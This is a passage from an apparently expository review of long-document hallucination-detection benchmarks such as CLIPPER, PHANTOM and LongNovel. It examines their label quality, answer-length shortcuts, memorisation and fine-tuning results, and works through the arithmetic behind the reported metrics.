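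The labels improved less, probably because an outline leaves out nine tenths of the book. The missing text may support a claim labeled false, as with the sentences that GPT-4o invented for BookSum. GPT-4o's check cannot catch this because it also uses only the outlines and the summary. If one pair in eleven is invalid, even a perfect detector would score only about 91% on such a test. NoCha's human check found only one bad pair in 76, although the two teams may not have been equally strict.

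### Training on model-written pairs

Pham and colleagues made 19,000 claims about 479 out-of-copyright novels and fine-tuned three small open models on 16,000 of them. Each training example contained the book, a claim, an explanation and a label. The test pairs came from 53 other novels.

| Model | CLIPPER's test, before | After | NoCha, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
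| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| ProLong-8B | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |

Fine-tuning raised Llama's pair accuracy by 48 points on the model-written pairs and by 16 points on the human-written ones. If a model's errors were independent, labelling 57% of single claims correctly would give it a pair accuracy of 32%, and labelling 87% correctly would give it 76%.

After training, the models still missed false claims more often than they rejected true ones. Among the claims that combine several chapters, the fine-tuned Qwen model mislabelled 37 true and 97 false ones. The paper gives the total as 1,000 pairs, but with that many pairs, accuracy per pair would be near 87%. With 500 pairs it would be 73.6%, which fits the published score. On that count, Qwen wrongly rejected 7% of the true claims and missed 19% of the false ones. Many of the misses involved small changes to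 an event. In one false claim, a crew explores a planet by landing its spaceship, but in the novel it uses a jet boat and never lands.

A detector might also learn to recognise false claims by their style. To test for this, Pham and colleagues ran the fine-tuned models on the claims without the books. Pair accuracy fell to between 14% and 25%, and they conclude that the claims are hard to tell apart without the text. But a model can score low on pairs and still have some ability on single claims. Pair accuracy is at least t + f − 1, where t and f are the accuracies on true and false claims, so a model with 25% on pairs could have labelled up to 63% of single claims correctly. Style may have helped a little, but it cannot explain scores of 75%.

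Memorisation is harder to rule out. CLIPPER's novels are old and widely available, so the models may have seen them in training. Before fine-tuning, the three models scored 0% when given only the title and author, and Pham and colleagues infer that memorisation did not affect the results. But Karpinska and colleagues had already warned against this kind of test, because a model that cannot recall a book unaided may still benefit from having been trained on it when given the text. This benefit is much smaller for NoCha's recent novels.

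Pham and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests mainly to the claims. CLIPPER's claims concern events important enough to appear in an outline, while human readers often write claims about details that an outline would omit. That is probably part of the reason, but NoCha also includes books of over 300,000 tokens, while CLIPPER's are at most 128,000, and the fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of claims written by Claude, which also wrote CLIPPER's test claims. Having readers write claims about CLIPPER's novels would separate the effect of the claims from that of the books.

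## False answers about financial filings in PHANTOM

Apart from NoCha's story collections, the tests on novels use different claims for long and short books, so the claims may explain a difference in scores. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, kept the claims fixed. They took short passages from financial filings, each with a question, a correct answer and a false one, and buried the passages in up to 30,000 tokens of other text. Detectors did worse as the text grew. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, later found that the dataset's false answers are on average more than twice as long as its correct ones. They also produced new false answers to PHANTOM's questions, and the length of the source had no measurable effect on their detector's performance with these answers.

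### A short passage in a growing document

The filings are documents that US companies and investment funds submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They include annual reports, announcements of major events, fund summaries and the proxy statements that shareholders receive before a vote. Chen and colleagues describe how the dataset came about:

1. Ji and colleagues took chunks of about 500 tokens from the filings, slightly less than a page of the harbour report, and paired them with questions.
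2. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, wrote a faithful answer and a hallucinated one.
3. Human experts validated a subset of these "seeds".
4. Ji and colleagues surrounded each chunk with real text from filings until the source had between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens. The chunk stood at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

If a detector rejects a false answer when it reads only the chunk but accepts it at 30,000 tokens, the added text is the likely cause. Comparing sources of equal length then shows whether the position of the evidence matters. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) suggests that it does, since models in that study used information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026) did not always find this pattern when they tried to reproduce it. In both studies, however, the models wrote answers rather than checking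 them.

The added text may also make some labels wrong. Ji and colleagues classify 81.3% of their hallucinations as misrepresentations of the source, 17.9% as unverifiable information and 0.8% as contradictions. An answer that cannot be verified from a 500-token chunk may be supported by a source 60 times as long, especially if the added text comes from the same filing. Wrong labels could therefore cause some of the decline at greater lengths, and validating the seeds would not reveal them.

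### The generator as a detector

Llama-3.3-70B wrote PHANTOM's answers and was also one of the detectors in the test. Thrift (2026), in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a blog review of the benchmark, gives the following F1 scores on the seeds:

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 0.882 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 0.848 |

The reasoning version of Qwen3 beat every closed model that Ji and colleagues tested, while the older Qwen2.5-7B scored only slightly above guessing. According to Thrift, all models did significantly worse at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing detectors within the study.

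Llama's first place is doubtful because Llama also wrote the answers, as Ji and colleagues point out. If it misread a passage when writing the "correct" answer, it would probably misread the passage the same way when checking that answer, and it would be scored as correct for agreeing with the wrong label. Llama leads Qwen3 by only 3.4 points, and these repeated misreadings could account for that lead.

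### What the length of an answer gives away

Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM without running any detector. The two answers in each pair share a question and a source.

| Length in words | Hallucinated answers | Supported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76.5 | 35.0 |
| Shortest | 28 | 1 |
| Lower quartile | 55 | 2 |
| Median | 67 | 25 |
| Upper quartile | 88 | 55 |

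Suppose the question is how much the repairs to the north pier cost. The supported answer might be "€2.3 million", while the hallucinated one might be a paragraph about steel prices and a revised budget.

A rule that flags every answer of 28 words or more would catch all the hallucinations. It would also pass at least half of the supported answers, because their median length is 25 words. Without using the filing, the rule would have a balanced accuracy of at least 75% and an F1 of at least 0.80, with "hallucinated" as the positive class. This F1 would be less than 0.05 below the ordinary Qwen3's 0.848, if the seeds have similar answer lengths and Qwen3's score uses the same positive class.

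Nothing would lead an off-the-shelf detector to treat long answers as false, and Qwen2.5-7B's poor score suggests that it didn't. But a detector can learn to do so from training examples. Ji and colleagues report that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on PHANTOM-style data improved it substantially, and they present fine-tuning as a promising remedy. Some of that improvement may come from answer length. Running the fine-tuned model without the filings, as Pham and colleagues did with CLIPPER's novels, would show how much.

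Numbers are a much weaker cue. At least one digit appears in 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the supported ones, so flagging every answer with a digit would give a balanced accuracy of only 52%.

Word overlap with the source is more informative. Chen and colleagues measured the share of an answer's three-word sequences that also occur in the source. "Divers found cracks in four supports" has four three-word sequences, all of which occur in the harbour report, so it scores 1. If "four" becomes "six", only two of the sequences occur in the report and the score falls to 0.5. The median score in PHANTOM is 0.545 for supported answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones.

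A simple cut-off would still misclassify many answers, because the scores of supported answers vary widely. A quarter of them score above 0.908 and are close to quotations, while another quarter score below 0.150, lower than most hallucinations. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to loose paraphrase. They do not explain how they scored answers of one or two words, which contain no three-word sequence and make up at least a quarter of the supported answers.

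Other datasets have a different kind of cue. *PARALLAX* (2026) measures detectors' AUROC on six widely used test sets. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated item as more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. Teacher forcing, in which a model processes a ready-made answer instead of writing its own, inflated AUROC by up to 0.43 in four of the sets. When *PARALLAX* controlled for this, most established detectors performed close to chance.

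### Nine types of error

PHANTOM's hallucinations are mostly of one kind, so Chen and colleagues made a more varied set. They had an unnamed language model write nine false answers to each of 454 questions. Entity, numerical and temporal errors change a name, a figure or a date. A regulatory error might be an invented legal requirement. Unsupported inferences add claims to an otherwise intact answer, while instruction drift alters the answer's existing content. PHANTOM-style errors imitate the original dataset.

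A verification pass then checked whether each answer really was a hallucination. Finally, an LLM judge tried to detect the hallucinations.

| Type of error | Attempts that produced a hallucination | Hallucinations that the judge missed |
|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-style | 66.3% | 46.8% |
| Reasoning error | 88.1% | 38.2% |
| Instruction drift | 87.2% | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 100% | 26.4% |
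| Reasoning hallucination | 99.8% | 23.6% |
| Entity | 78.8% | 17.6% |
| Temporal | 97.1% | 11.1% |
| Numerical | 88.1% | 6.8% |
| Regulatory | 99.6% | 5.3% |

The generator failed in 431 of 4,085 usable attempts, or 10.6%. FactCC and HaluEval would have labelled all the answers from these failed attempts "hallucinated". The verification pass seems to have been automatic, and Chen and colleagues report no human check of it, so the failure rates are uncertain.

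One in three PHANTOM-style errors failed, so some of the labels in PHANTOM itself may also be wrong. If a third of its answers labeled as hallucinated were actually supported, a perfect detector would have an F1 of only about 80%. The true share is probably much lower, because experts validated PHANTOM and Llama scored 0.916. The new errors may also have come from a different model with different instructions.

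PHANTOM-style errors also have the highest miss rate, at 46.8%. This may be because many of these answers are borderline, so the verification pass and the judge disagree about them. If so, some of the misses are disputed labels rather than failures of detection.

The miss rates conflict with another table in the same paper, which compares the judge with an improved version. There, the original judge has an accuracy of 100% on temporal errors, even though it supposedly missed 11.1% of them. On unsupported inferences it has 89.6%, which cannot be reconciled with a miss rate of 26.4%, because all 454 attempts at this type produced hallucinations. Numerical errors are among the easiest in both tables, and reasoning errors are the hardest of the eight types that both include, so the broad ranking is more reliable than the individual figures. (There is a smaller slip in the discussion of failed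 attempts, where the text counts five types with a success rate of at least 97% and the table shows four.)

### Small edits and large departures

Chen and colleagues found that a changed digit was easier to notice than a rewritten answer. They measured how close each false answer was to the correct one, partly with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. For example, "The pier reopened in June" and "The pier reopened in November" share four of six words, a similarity of 0.67.

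Entity and numerical errors had average similarities of 0.58 to 0.60 and were about 50 words long on average. PHANTOM-style errors and reasoning hallucinations had similarities of 0.30 to 0.42 and averaged nearly 90 words, and the judge missed far more of them. Within types, too, the judge was more likely to miss an answer the further it departed from the correct one or from the wording of the source. Chen and colleagues count seven of the nine types as following this pattern, but only five pass their significance threshold.

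Numbers carried over from the correct answer had opposite effects on detection in two types of hallucination. Among unsupported inferences, the hallucinations that the judge caught kept more of the correct numbers than those it missed (78% versus 61%). Among cases of instruction drift, those it missed kept more (69% versus 48%). Chen and colleagues suggest that an invented claim is easy to spot when it follows an intact answer, whereas familiar numbers make it harder to notice a change to the answer itself.

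A simpler explanation for why the judge caught small edits so well is that it may have been shown the correct answer. The prompt for the improved version includes the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether the original prompt did too. If it did, the judge could compare two nearly identical sentences and spot the changed figure. A long answer in different words would be harder to compare, and the judge might well accept it as a fuller version of the correct one. Without the correct answer, the judge would have to find the right passage in the filing to notice a wrong figure, and small edits might then be harder to catch than long answers.

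### Why length mattered in one study and not the other

Chen and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into four equal groups by the length of the source. The judge missed between 19% and 24% of the hallucinations in each group. They also found no significant difference in source length between the nine types of error. This follows from using the same questions for every type, so it doesn't show whether length makes errors harder to detect.

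The first result is real evidence, but it is less precise than thousands of answers would normally make it, because some questions were much harder than others. The judge caught every hallucination for 80 of the 454 questions and missed every one for four. Miss rates per question had a standard deviation of 17.8 percentage points, so with about 114 questions in a group, each group's average has a margin of error of about three points. The comparison could easily miss a difference of a few points between short and long sources. PHANTOM is better suited to finding such a difference because it tests the same question at several lengths.

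The two studies also count different mistakes. The flat rate of 19% to 24% counts only missed hallucinations, while PHANTOM's scores also depend on how detectors treat supported answers. A detector that overlooks the relevant passage in a long filing may reject a correct answer, which would lower its PHANTOM score but not raise the newer study's miss rate.

If the judge had the correct answer, that alone could explain why length did not matter. A judge given the pier's November reopening date can reject "June" without reading the harbour report. The models may also differ in ability. The result therefore doesn't overturn PHANTOM's finding, which concerns detectors that had to rely on the filing.

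### An accuracy lower than flagging everything

Chen and colleagues report that the first judge labelled 80.2% of the answers correctly and the improved version labelled 95.6% correctly. But 3,654 of the 4,085 answers were hallucinated, so labelling every answer as hallucinated would have been correct 89.4% of the time.

That comparison makes the first judge look worse than it was. Its miss rates work out to 797 missed hallucinations, and its accuracy of 80.2% means about 809 errors in total, so only about 12 can have been false alarms.

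| First judge | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3,654 hallucinated answers | 2,857 | 797 |
| 431 supported answers | about 12 | about 419 |

If the miss rates are right, the model's balanced accuracy was about 88%, compared with 50% for flagging every answer. Its ordinary accuracy depended mostly on how many false answers it missed, because the set had so few supported answers that avoiding false alarms made little difference.

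The first judge's precision in detecting hallucinated answers on this set was 99.6%. If only one answer in twenty were hallucinated and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 60%.

The improved version first decides whether an answer is hallucinated and then assigns a type. It made 181 errors. Based on the number of answers it assigned to each type, it missed about 150 hallucinations and raised at most 36 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of roughly 95%. The published comparison by type omits PHANTOM-style errors, but subtracting the other eight types from the total gives an accuracy of 89.0% for them, the lowest of the nine.

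Identifying the type of error was much harder. The first judge named the correct type for 44.7% of the hallucinations and never correctly identified instruction drift or reasoning hallucinations, probably because its prompt did not list them as options. The improved version reached 56.1%, even though its list leaves out PHANTOM-style errors.

The 95.6% is a poor guide to how well the improved judge would work in practice, mainly because the judge's prompt includes the correct answer, which an analyst asking a model about a filing would not have. Chen and colleagues also tested the new prompt on the same answers they had used to design it. The supported answers in this set all came from failed attempts to write a false one, so they may be easier or harder to recognise than those from a model asked to answer correctly.

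One advantage of using failed attempts is that both classes came from the same prompts, so a detector can learn less from how an answer is written. The average word overlap with the source was 0.271 for hallucinated answers and 0.321 for supported ones, a much smaller gap than between the medians in PHANTOM. A fairer test of the improved judge would keep these answers, add ordinary correct ones of similar length, and leave the correct answer out of the prompt.

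## Summaries of novels from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens in LongNovel

PHANTOM's longest sources are 30,000 tokens, slightly shorter than the harbour report. *LongNovel*, published in August 2026, uses sources of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and each hypothesis is a whole summary of roughly 900 to 1,500 words. Most of the commercial models did worse on longer sources, but DeepSeek-v4-flash had a higher balanced accuracy on the longest sources (83%) than on the shortest (78.5%).

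### How the sources and summaries came about

The team, which includes researchers at East China Normal University and the video company iQIYI, used 29 Chinese novels and the English chapters of BookSum. They divided the novels into pieces of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. One annotator summarised each piece and two others revised the summary.

The team made each long source by joining consecutive pieces until the text reached the target length, and joined the pieces' summaries too. Gemini 3 Pro then compressed the joined summaries to 900 words for the shortest sources and 1,500 for the longest. Each source starts about halfway through the previous one, so neighbouring sources share much of their text.

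The test set has 600 summaries, 200 each for sources of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and 100 each for 64,000 and 100,000. Half are hallucinated at every length. The team obtained hallucinated summaries in two ways:

- GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o summarised the sources, and a panel of other models labelled the results. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored a summary and gave reasons, then Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision. The errors are natural, but the labels depend on the panel.
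- GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote human summaries to contain up to three of eight types of error.

Applied to the passage about the north pier, the eight types might look like this:

| Type | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Entity | Divers found cracks in the south pier. |
| Numerical | The repairs cost €3.2 million. |
| Relation | Anna Berg's colleague becomes her sister. |
| Logical inversion | The pier did not reopen in November. |
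| Event | The authority demolished the pier in March. |
| Temporal | The authority closed the pier, and divers then found cracks. |
| Causal | The closure of the pier caused the cracks. |
| Event fabrication | Local fishermen protested against the closure. |

Only the last type is an insertion. Its prompt requires a "deceptive" sentence that fits the style of the summary. One variant repeats an earlier event as if it were happening for the first time.

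Detectors give a score from 0 to 5 instead of a yes or no, and 3 or more counts as "supported". A 5 means no hallucinations, a 4 allows slight over-inference, and a 3 allows vaguer wording, a changed tone or simplified causes. Clear errors in a name, date, number or event should lower the score to 2. This scale is more lenient than strict entailment, so a detector that requires strict entailment will raise false alarms.

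Two researchers checked 204 of the 600 test summaries, comparing each hallucinated summary with a faithful one, as in NoCha's pairs. Their agreement with each other was 0.902, but the team does not report how often they corrected a label. Comparing two summaries was also easier than the detectors' task of judging each summary alone.

### Accuracy as the source grows

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
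|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 77.5% | 73.5% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |

The team concludes from these balanced accuracies that both commercial and open models perform worse as length increases. DeepSeek-v4-flash was an exception, and Qwen3-32B was weak at every length.

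Some of the declines could also be due to chance. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence intervals are 58% to 76% for Claude, 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2 and 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-v4-flash. Claude's drop of 8.5 points between the shortest and longest sources has a margin of error of about 11 points, and GPT-5.2's drop is smaller, at 4.5 points. The true margins are probably wider, because many summaries cover the same few books or overlapping parts of one book, and these calculations treat them as independent.

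The evidence of a decline is stronger for the two older DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-v3 caught 58% of the hallucinated summaries at 16,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000, and DeepSeek-r1 fell from 59% to 38%. Chance would not easily explain drops of over 20 points, even with so few items.

The four sets differ in more than source length. Summaries of the longest sources are two thirds longer than summaries of the shortest, so a detector has more sentences to check. The mix of errors also changes. If every rewritten summary counts as hallucinated and every compressed human summary as supported, rewritten summaries make up 61% of the hallucinated items at 32,000 tokens and 40% at 100,000. PHANTOM isolates the effect of length better because only the source changes.

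Models' memory of the novels may hide some of that effect. *CNNSum* (2024), by some of the same researchers, warns that older summary datasets, including BookSum, have probably leaked into training data. In one of LongNovel's examples, a summary of *Sense and Sensibility* has Elinor fall for Robert Ferrars instead of his brother Edward. A model that remembers the novel can catch this error without reading the source, however long it is. Separate scores for the Chinese and English halves would help, but the team does not publish them.

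DeepSeek-v4-flash's results show that accuracy need not fall as sources grow to 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek (2026) designed the model for inputs of up to a million tokens, so the longest sources use a tenth of its capacity. Models also differ widely when they answer questions about documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of eleven models fell by an average of 23.9 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. One of them, GLM 4.6, did worse at 200,000 tokens than the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B did at 32,000.

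### Two detectors with the same balanced accuracy

At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have a balanced accuracy of 67%, but their MCCs are 0.433 and 0.340, so they must make different kinds of mistakes.

Let *s* be the share of supported summaries that a detector accepts and *h* the share of hallucinated summaries that it catches. When the two classes are the same size,

balanced accuracy = (s + h) / 2

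MCC = (s + h − 1) / √(1 − (s − h)²)

For a given balanced accuracy above 50%, MCC is lowest when *s* and *h* are equal and rises as they move apart. DeepSeek-v3's balanced accuracy gives *s* + *h* = 1.34. Putting this and the MCC of 0.433 into the second formula gives a gap of about 0.62 between *s* and *h*, so one is 0.98 and the other 0.36.

The formulas cannot show which is which, because neither measure changes when the classes are swapped. DeepSeek-v3 might catch 36% of the hallucinated summaries and wrongly flag 2% of the supported ones, or it might catch 98% and wrongly flag 64%. The full results in the appendix settle the matter:

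| Model at 100,000 tokens | Supported summaries accepted | Hallucinated summaries caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 49 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

DeepSeek-v3 tended to accept too many summaries, like most of the models in BAMBOO. When it flagged a summary, it was right 18 times out of 19, but it missed nearly two thirds of the hallucinated summaries. Claude found almost twice as many, but a third of the summaries it flagged were not hallucinated. GLM-4-9B, one of the open models, accepted every summary at 64,000 and 100,000 tokens.

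The cut between 2 and 3 may partly explain DeepSeek-v3's leniency. If the model often detects an error but still gives the summary a 3, a stricter cut would catch more hallucinations without changing the model. The team publishes only the final labels, so readers cannot check this.

### Step-by-step prompts, retrieval and voting

The team tried several ways to improve on a single prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model must write out its analysis before it gives a score. With retrieval, the model checks each small segment of the summary against only part of the source. The table shows the results for 100,000 tokens.

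| Model | Method | Supported accepted | Hallucinated caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single prompt | 66% | 68% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Step by step | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | Single prompt | 70% | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | Step by step | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | Retrieval | 68% | 82% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Single prompt | 98% | 36% | 67% |
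| DeepSeek-v3 | Step by step | 92% | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Retrieval | 8% | 92% | 50% |

Writing out the analysis helped Claude at three of the four lengths, though its eight-point gain here meant only eight more correct answers out of 100. The written analysis lowered DeepSeek-v3's balanced accuracy at every length because the model caught fewer hallucinations. DeepSeek-r1 also did worse at every length. It already reasons before answering, so the extra instruction may have done little more than make its output longer.

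Retrieval works as follows:

1. A program cuts the source into blocks of 3,500 characters and the summary into segments of about 75 characters, keeping sentences whole.
2. An embedding model finds the block most similar to each segment. The program prefers matches that follow the order of the story.
3. The detector scores the segment against that block and a wide stretch of text on either side.
4. If the score is 2 or lower, the detector scores the segment again with the whole source. A second low score means that the whole summary counts as hallucinated.

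The retrieved stretches are so wide that the detector still reads about 59,000 tokens at a time from the longest sources, so retrieval does little to avoid long texts. The bigger change is that the detector judges one segment at a time. With this change, DeepSeek-v3 went from accepting almost everything to rejecting almost everything. The team attributes this to errors accumulating across segments, the same problem as in claim-by-claim checking. Consistent with this explanation, DeepSeek-v3 did better with longer segments, which meant fewer decisions per summary. GPT-5.2, which makes fewer mistakes per segment, scored about the same as before.

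Voting did not help much either. A majority vote of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude had a balanced accuracy of 82% at 100,000 tokens, one point below DeepSeek-v4-flash alone. The other two models were much weaker, so even if all three made their mistakes independently, their majority would reach only about 84%. When DeepSeek-v3 and DeepSeek-r1 voted with Claude, balanced accuracy was 68%. The two DeepSeek models accepted nearly all supported summaries but missed most hallucinated ones, so they usually outvoted Claude.

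Prompt order affected Claude's accuracy more than any of these methods did. Putting the summary before the novel instead of after it lowered Claude's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 59% at 16,000 tokens and from 67% to 48% at 100,000. GPT-5.2's accuracy did not fall at 16,000 tokens and fell by three points at 100,000. No single order suits every model, since gpt-3.5 did best in BAMBOO when the instruction and hypothesis came first.

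### Models that did not give a verdict

Llama-3.1-8B had a balanced accuracy of 52.5% at 16,000 tokens, 7.7% at 32,000 and 0% beyond that, with an MCC of −1. A detector with an MCC of −1 would normally become perfect if its answers were reversed, but Llama gave no usable answers to reverse. The team counted every response without a valid score as wrong, and when they read Llama's failures, they found only endless repetition or new summaries of the novel.

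Claude occasionally made the same mistake. Given one source of 100,000 tokens, it wrote a long synopsis of a crime novel, with sections on the murders, characters and themes, but never judged the summary.

Counting such responses as wrong makes sense for someone who needs a working detector, but it mixes two abilities, since a model might recognise a false summary and still fail to follow its instructions after a whole novel. Llama's collapse may also be partly due to the setup. The same model judged claims about whole novels in CLIPPER, so long texts do not always prevent it from answering. LongNovel's prompt is more complicated, with a six-point scale, eight error types and a fixed output format. LongNovel also used its own settings to extend the models' input limits, which could have badly affected Llama's performance.

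### Fine-tuning on rewritten summaries

Fine-tuning on 5,354 summaries of sources about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens long improved the open models far more than any prompt did. The balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from 56.8% to 77.3% at 16,000 tokens and from 48% to 76% at 100,000, although none of its training sources were that long. After fine-tuning, it did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on the longest novels.

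At 16,000 tokens, nearly all of the gain came from adding human summaries and their rewritten versions to the training data. Training on the models' own summaries alone raised the score by less than one point, to 57.7%. The team takes this as evidence that rewritten summaries are especially good training material. But the full training set is nearly three times as large as the set of models' own summaries, and the test set contains summaries that the same models rewrote with the same prompts.

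The mix of summaries in the test could explain much of the improvement. Suppose a detector flagged every rewritten summary and accepted all the others, including those with errors that models had made by accident. The second column below shows how many hallucinated summaries it would catch, under the same assumption about labels as before.

| Source length | Rewritten share of hallucinated summaries | Caught by fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Caught by fine-tuned Qwen3-32B |
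|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 48% | 57% | 60% |
| 32,000 | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| 64,000 | 54% | 62% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 54% | 50% |

The fine-tuned models caught at most 14 percentage points more than this imaginary detector, and they accepted between 91% and 98% of the supported summaries. The models could be catching most injected hallucinations and few natural ones, but we can't confirm this because the team gives no separate scores for the two kinds.

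A detector might recognise some rewritten summaries without reading the source, as with the altered summary of *The Prince*. An event that happens twice, or an effect that comes before its cause, can look wrong on its own.

A detector could also use style to judge whether the other summaries are supported. Compressed human summaries are always supported in this test, while most of the summaries by GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o are hallucinated. A detector that accepted only the compressed human summaries would have a balanced accuracy of 82% to 91%, depending on the length. None of the systems did better at any length. Word count might also be a clue, because Gemini compressed the human summaries to set lengths. *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple measures of length often match or beat more sophisticated detectors.

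*ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers from models that use software tools, shows how obvious such clues can be. In one class of hallucinations, 99% of the answers ended with a question beginning "Would you like", and answer length alone was enough to identify two other classes. To fix the length problem, the researchers kept the answers and changed the accompanying context until the label flipped. The same answer then appears under both labels, so a detector has to use the context to tell them apart.

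Still, a clue in the data does not always influence a model trained on it. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), a classifier found a real statistical clue in artificial training data, but the model trained on that data showed no measurable sign of relying on it. Which model writes the errors may also matter less. In *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test on Korean financial texts, detectors' recall for most error types differed by at most about ten points between errors injected by GPT-4o and those injected by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

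LongNovel's results at 100,000 tokens also count against a purely stylistic explanation. Training Qwen3-8B on only the models' own summaries raised its score from 48% to 71%, compared with 76% after training on the full set. This training included no rewritten summaries, so the model cannot have learned to recognise them from it. It may have learned to spot natural errors, or just to give valid answers after a very long text. Testing the fine-tuned models without the novels, as in CLIPPER, would help to settle this.

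### Errors that models miss and errors they imagine

Models found wrong numbers and events most easily and had the most trouble with wrong time order and causes. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the temporal ones. An error counted as identified only if the model's explanation named it, which is a stricter test than flagging the summary as hallucinated. Chen and colleagues found temporal errors fairly easy to detect in financial answers, but those errors were wrong dates. Temporal errors in LongNovel put events in the wrong order, so a detector has to locate two passages to notice one. The human checkers also agreed least on temporal errors.

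Many of the missed errors wrongly combine real details from the novel. In one historical novel, the emperor sends 70,000 men to Vietnam and leads 40,000 against a rebellion at home. In one summary, he leads 70,000 men against the rebels, and DeepSeek-v4 gave that summary a perfect score. In a fantasy novel, a woman named Chen Ying can see an object's past by touching it. Qwen3-32B gave full marks to a summary that assigns this ability to the man she is talking to.

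Other models rejected true sentences. InternLM2.5-20B rejected the claim that two children came from an orphanage, although they explain in the novel why they ran away from it. GLM-4-9B flagged a summary for changing "striking Alec with her glove" to the identical phrase. Qwen3-8B sometimes listed hallucinations but still gave a score of 3, which counts as "supported".

Claude's false alarms were more sophisticated. In one novel, a character tells an ally that his plan is already in motion and that he need only wait quietly. In the summary, the character advises the ally to wait quietly for the right moment. Claude rejected this as a changed event, and also classed an ambiguous phrase about someone's eldest brother as a numerical error. The team considers the summary an accurate paraphrase. Claude's first objection has some basis, since waiting for a plan to work is slightly different from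 waiting for the right moment to act. Under the scoring rules, though, a slight shift in meaning should lose one point, not three. Some of Claude's false alarms may therefore come from applying a stricter standard rather than from misunderstanding the novel.

### Newer models on long documents

The models in LongNovel were no longer the strongest by late 2026, but the closest results for newer models come from tests in which models write answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has models answer questions that require reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Kimi K3 has the best score, 88.7%. In the firm's test on long medical records, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.9% for accuracy, which measures whether answers contradict the record. These results suggest that newer models can use sources of this length well, so DeepSeek-v4-flash's 83% is unlikely to be the limit.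 This evidence is indirect because a model that rarely contradicts a document in its own answers may still overlook a false sentence in someone else's summary.

Difficulty may now matter more than length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier versions, but all did much worse on harder versions of the same length.

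## Injected hallucinations compared with natural ones

LongNovel tested detectors on injected and natural errors together, so a detector that caught only the injected ones could still have scored well. Other studies allow a comparison between the two. A fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's injected errors but only 0.671 and 0.663 on two sets of natural ones. An LLM judge's F1 fell from 0.825 to 0.617 and 0.694 on the same sets. Most of the judge's drop comes from a difference in the base rate of errors, but much of the fine-tuned detector's drop reflects worse detection.

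### Where benchmark errors come from

Belikova and Rykov call benchmarks with injected errors synthetic, and add a semi-natural group between synthetic and natural ones. In semi-natural benchmarks, models make their own mistakes, but under conditions that make mistakes likely. For example, in PsiloQA, models answered questions without the text they needed, and HaluEval-Wild consists of user queries chosen because they tend to cause errors.

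Belikova and Rykov warn that synthetic errors may carry traces of how they were made, so a good score on them may not carry over to natural errors. They did not test this.

### How people labelled TRIVIA+

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, by a team at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, compares injected hallucinations with natural ones. The team built a benchmark, TRIVIA+, from five existing sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, web pages and medical papers. The sources average 9,300 characters, about four pages of the harbour report, but half are barely longer than one page and the longest would fill nearly forty.

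1. A large commercial model answered the questions. The team kept only answers that shared very few words with the reference answer, expecting more hallucinations among them.
2. Two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answered the same questions.
3. Human annotators labelled each sentence of each answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. "Supplementary" covers remarks that don't bear on the question.
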